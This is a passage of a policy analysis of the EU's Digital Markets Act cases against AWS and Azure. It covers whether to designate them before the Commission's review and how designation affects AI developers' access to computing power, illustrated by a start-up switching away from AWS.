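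The DMA's tying bans probably don't help, because Microsoft does not require these customers to use Azure. Even a wider version of Article 5(8) might not cover the problem, since customers who pay more for an alternative still have one. A delegated act therefore looks like a poor way to address the problem.

Competition law is the more obvious route. Google complained to the Commission about the terms but withdrew the complaint in November 2025, after the Commission opened the cloud investigations. The EU named the use of strength in neighbouring software markets as a concern in its note to the OECD.

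Zoboli also reports the counterargument that competition in the cloud does not depend on the price of older software, because open-source alternatives dominate important parts of the market. Her paper draws partly on a closed meeting attended by two Microsoft representatives and nobody from any other cloud provider, although the conclusions are her own. The counterargument is convincing for a company starting from scratch, but a company with ten years of programs built around SQL Server would have to rewrite many of them to use an open-source database.

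### Designating first or waiting

The Commission moved to designate AWS and Azure without waiting for its own report on whether the DMA's duties suit them. ICLE calls the sequence "backward", and a participant in Zoboli's meeting compared it to "building the house from the roof".

ICLE argues that the Commission should first explain why the Data Act is inadequate, especially as the Act's central ban has not yet taken effect. In 2023 the French competition authority had concluded that existing competition law and the proposed Data Act could deal with most of the risks it had found, and the Dutch authority, ACM, had also seen the Data Act as the right remedy for lock-in. Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* makes the same case and adds that the DMA would deter investment and slow innovation.

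Some of these objections are hard to reconcile. If few of the duties affect the cloud, complying with them should not greatly reduce investment. Legal uncertainty is a more plausible harm, because Amazon and Microsoft risk very large fines under rules written mainly for other kinds of service.

Supporters of designation think waiting would let the two companies strengthen their position. Max von Thun, the Open Markets Institute's European director, accused them in the institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* of using their dominance to lock in customers and "extract rents from European businesses and governments". Zoboli reports that civil society groups and members of the European Parliament also feared that further delay by the Commission would damage the DMA's credibility. Smaller cloud providers made similar objections when the British regulator chose voluntary commitments.

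Before the EU adopted the Data Act, the cloud industry drew up voluntary codes of conduct on switching, known as SWIPO. The codes had little uptake or effect, which contributed to the EU's decision to adopt binding rules.

The DMA's procedure is also a reason to designate early. A delegated act binds only gatekeepers, so a new cloud duty would apply to no one until the Commission had designated a cloud provider. If the Commission had waited for the May 2027 report before opening the designation cases, a twelve-month investigation and the six-month compliance period would have delayed the first duties until late 2028. Opening the cases first brings those duties forward by nearly a year and a half. Until the Commission changes the rules, however, customers will gain mainly easier access to their data and some protection against a provider that competes with them.

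## What the investigations mean for access to AI computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving its users can take even more. Most developers rent these chips, often from AWS or Azure. The designations could therefore affect how easily an AI company can get computing power or switch suppliers.

### How AI developers get computing power

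The simplest way to get AI computing power is to rent chips by the hour. AWS and Azure both rent out Nvidia's chips, and AWS also offers a chip it designed, Trainium. Neoclouds, such as the American company CoreWeave and the Dutch company Nebius, mainly rent out AI chips and offer fewer of the databases and other tools that large clouds provide.

Because chips are scarce, large developers reserve capacity years ahead, sometimes in data centres that aren't built yet. A long contract helps the provider borrow money to build, but the developer may have to pay even if it needs less computing than it expected.

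Start-ups often begin with credits from a large cloud provider, which give them a fixed amount of free computing for a limited time. The provider hopes they will build their products on its cloud and stay.

Hyperscalers also invest in developers that promise to spend money with them. In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and possibly $20 billion more later. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years.

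The large cloud providers also sell access to finished AI models. A bank with its records on AWS can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and pay for it on its AWS bill, without renting any chips itself. Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, works similarly. Amazon and Microsoft can therefore earn money from models that other companies built.

The table gives some of the largest arrangements that the companies announced between October 2025 and April 2026.

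| Developer | Sources of computing power |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $250 billion of Azure services; $38 billion of AWS services over seven years, later expanded by $100 billion over eight years |
| Anthropic | More than $100 billion of AWS technology over ten years; $30 billion of Azure services; up to one million of Google's AI chips |
| Mistral (France) | $830 million of borrowing to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips |

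OpenAI also buys computing from Oracle and CoreWeave. Mistral is building its own computing supply but still sells models through Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's service.

### The Commission's two findings on AI

In preliminary findings in June 2026, the European Commission said that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships "have become a decisive factor in cloud procurement". It also said that AI is significantly raising demand for cloud-related services, and that much of the extra demand seems to stay inside the two companies' own ecosystems.

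The Commission worded the finding on demand more cautiously and published no figure for it. Stan described it as being about demand for AI computing, but "cloud-related services" is broader and could include storage and databases. If a company trains a model on a neocloud's chips but stores its growing data on Azure, Azure still retains some of the new demand.

It is hard to say whether AI is strengthening the two companies without a figure for their share of AI spending. AWS and Azure already have more than half of the EU market. If they also win about half of new AI spending, their combined position stays roughly the same. AI would entrench them further if they won a larger share, or if customers who came for AI then moved their other work to the same cloud.

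In July 2025 the British inquiry group concluded that AI had not yet materially changed cloud competition. The companies announced all the arrangements in the table after that, and the later evidence is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that rivals can compete with AWS and Microsoft in AI computing. Neoclouds had about 5% of the cloud market in early 2026. Their share of AI computing is probably higher, because the cloud market also includes ordinary storage and computing, which they sell much less of. Oracle reported $523 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of November 2025, more than five times the figure a year earlier, and OpenAI accounted for much of the increase. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts in October 2025, and OpenAI signed its first large contract with AWS within days.

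But neocloud revenue is a poor measure of competition with the hyperscalers, which are major customers of the neoclouds. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. When Microsoft rents CoreWeave's chips to serve its own customers, CoreWeave adds to Microsoft's capacity rather than taking business from it. OpenAI also stayed with Azure after gaining more freedom to use other cloud providers. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers, about 45% of it from OpenAI.

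OpenAI's contract with AWS also affects the two designations differently. It strengthens AWS's position, but it is evidence that a very large customer can take new work away from Azure. The Commission has to assess each service separately, so it cannot simply treat the contract as demand that stayed within AWS and Azure combined.

The finding on partnerships is easier to accept, at least as a description of the disadvantage smaller clouds face. Claude has been available through all three hyperscalers since November 2025, so a customer who wants it doesn't have to choose AWS. But smaller European clouds have mostly had to offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that wants a leading closed model on the same cloud as its data therefore has a strong reason to choose a hyperscaler.

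### What a forecast about AI would have to prove

In June the Commission found that AWS and Azure were entrenched because of their long-standing lead, but the DMA also lets it rely on a forecast that a company will soon become entrenched. A forecast about AI would matter more if the Commission had to defend or replace that reasoning.

A General Court judgment suggests how carefully the Commission would have to support it. On 3 June 2026 the court annulled Meta's designation for Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods. Marketplace could be an online intermediation service under the DMA only if businesses used it to sell to consumers. Meta's terms barred business sellers, so the Commission identified them indirectly, by looking for accounts with many listings. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish. After that,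 the Commission's method no longer identified any business users.

The Commission had relied on data from the previous three years. According to the European Union's press release on the judgment, the court held that this was an error of law because a decision's legality depends on the facts and law when it is adopted. The court also found the reasoning inadequate and called the factors behind it "hypothetical and incomplete". Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma* recounts that the Commission had described Meta's limits as future measures that the company was still introducing.

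The Marketplace case was about whether a service belonged in one of the DMA's categories. Cloud computing is plainly one of those categories, so applying the judgment to a forecast about AI is an inference. But the Commission must give adequate reasons and consider current facts in any designation decision. To forecast that AI will entrench Azure, it would need to examine OpenAI's contracts with AWS and Oracle and the growth of neoclouds, and explain why these are unlikely to weaken Azure's position. It would also need a separate analysis for AWS. Market shares from before the OpenAI contracts would not be enough.

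However, the court does not demand certainty. In the same judgment, it upheld Meta's designation for Messenger because the Commission had specifically analysed how the service worked and how businesses used it. Wolters Kluwer concludes that the Commission need not examine every circumstance surrounding a service. The court could therefore uphold a forecast that has recent evidence and a clear explanation, even if the market later developed differently.

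Relying only on a forecast that a company will become entrenched would also give customers less protection. Under Article 17(4), the Commission could then impose only those duties from a shorter list that are needed to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means. The list includes data portability, business users' access to their data and fair conditions for ending a service. It leaves out the ban on using business users' non-public data to compete with them, the ban on tying core platform services together and the rule on switching between software products.

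### Whether the designations cover AI models

If Amazon Bedrock counts as part of AWS's cloud computing service, the DMA's duties apply to it too. There are good reasons to include it. The DMA defines cloud computing broadly, as access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A Bedrock customer sends a question to a model that runs on Amazon's shared chips, and Amazon supplies more computing as demand grows. The EU directive that the definition comes from also lists applications and services among "computing resources".

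Amazon could reply that the customer is buying a model's answers, not access to computing resources. If every AI service that runs on shared chips counted as cloud computing, ordinary chatbots would too. This objection is weaker for Bedrock than for a chatbot, because Amazon sells Bedrock as part of AWS to customers who build their own software with it. The public reports of the December decisions do not settle whether Bedrock counts as cloud computing.

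The general approach in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), the first review of the DMA, also supports including Bedrock. The Commission said that the DMA already covers an AI service if it is an integral part of a designated service, and that a distinct AI service could need its own designation. The Commission also plans to assess whether some AI services are "virtual assistants", one of the DMA's ten categories.

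ICLE points out that the Commission cannot designate a company for an AI product that fits none of the DMA's ten categories, however important the product becomes. Designating AWS and Azure also places no duties on OpenAI or Anthropic when they sell their models directly.

Developers that sell models through Bedrock would benefit most from the duty that bars Amazon from using their non-public data to compete with them, because Amazon sells its own family of models, called Nova.

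The European Commission's question-and-answer page *DMA Review* lists five concerns about AI, including "cloud dependencies" (in particular, access to cloud services for training and running models). The others are interoperability, gatekeepers' favouring of their own AI services, access to data and cooperation between regulators. The Commission opened two AI-related proceedings in January 2026, but they are about Google's Android system and its search data. The three cloud investigations are its only response under the DMA so far to the concern about computing power.

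Several respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted more of the DMA's duties to apply to cloud services, while others saw no need for new rules because they did not expect the market to "tip" towards a single winner. The Open Markets Institute called the Commission's review of the DMA a missed opportunity to deal with limited competition in cloud and AI. According to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission did signal that "targeted changes" to the duties for cloud services might be necessary.

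The DMA does not ban investments tied to cloud spending. As gatekeepers, Amazon and Microsoft already have to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies. By the end of 2025, gatekeepers had together reported 55 deals, and the vast majority of those reported in 2025 concerned AI. But the duty covers mergers and deals that give the buyer control, and generally not minority stakes without control, even when the AI developer receiving the investment promises to spend billions on the investor's cloud.

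### A start-up that wants to leave AWS

Suppose a European start-up keeps 100 terabytes of training data on AWS and has written its training code there. It wants to move to a neocloud that has idle chips at a lower price, but it still has AWS credits and has promised to spend a minimum amount on AWS that year. The table gives the likely effect of the Data Act and of AWS's designation on each obstacle.

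| Obstacle | Data Act | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the data | Helps | Helps if the start-up keeps using both clouds |
| Code written for Amazon's chips | Helps little | Does not help |
| Promised spending | Helps partly | May help |
| Unused credits | Does not help | Does not help |
| Finding enough chips | Does not help | Does not help |

Moving the data is a relatively small problem. At AWS's long-standing list prices, sending 100 terabytes out of its cloud costs about $8,000. If the start-up rents 64 chips at $3 an hour each, it spends that much on computing in less than two days. AWS already waives the fee for customers who leave, and the Data Act's ban on switching charges will require it to do so from 12 January 2027.

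If the start-up keeps its data on AWS and sends new batches to the neocloud each day, the Data Act still lets AWS charge for the transfers at cost. The DMA's right to free data access could spare the start-up that expense.

How hard it is to move the code depends mostly on the chips. If the start-up trained its model on Nvidia chips at AWS, much of the code should work on the neocloud's Nvidia chips. If it used Amazon's Trainium chips, which are available only through AWS, it may have to rewrite and retest the parts that depend on Amazon's software. The Data Act requires Amazon to help customers switch providers, but not to rewrite their programs. No DMA duty requires Amazon to make Trainium code run on Nvidia chips.

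The start-up's spending commitment could cost it more than the data transfer. The Data Act lets the start-up begin switching after at most two months' notice. But the Act's definition of switching charges excludes early-termination penalties, so Amazon may still be able to charge one. The DMA's ban on disproportionate termination conditions is more likely to help a start-up that signed Amazon's standard terms than a large company that negotiated its own contract.

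The start-up will probably lose its remaining credits, because it can spend them only with Amazon. Neither law gives it a right to exchange them for cash or transfer them to another provider. The neocloud could offer its own credits, but a small provider can afford fewer than Amazon can.

The start-up can move only because the neocloud has idle chips. If another customer reserves them, the start-up has no legal right to a share. The DMA does not regulate the price of AI chips or how providers allocate them, so Amazon could reserve its newest chips for Anthropic or its own researchers without breaching any specific DMA duty.

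The duty most relevant to AI computing power is the fair-access rule in Article 6(12), which does not yet apply to cloud services. If the Commission extended the rule to cloud services after its third investigation, a start-up could challenge general terms that gave Amazon's partners unfair priority, but the rule wouldn't guarantee the start-up any particular number of chips.

Even if the interoperability rule in Article 6(7) applied to the cloud, it would help another company's product work with AWS's hardware but wouldn't entitle that company to any amount of computing power.

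### Increasing the supply

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is aimed more directly at the shortage. The Commission announced the act in April 2025, in its AI Continent Action Plan, and set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It wanted to speed up permits for data centres that meet sustainability requirements and make it easier for them to get land and energy. More capacity would give the start-up more providers to choose from, whether or not those providers were gatekeepers.

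The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council would both have to approve it, and developers would then need time to build the data centres and buy chips for them. The EU is also planning "AI gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which public and private investors would finance together. A start-up that needs computing power sooner can apply to the EU's existing AI factories, which give small companies free time on public supercomputers.
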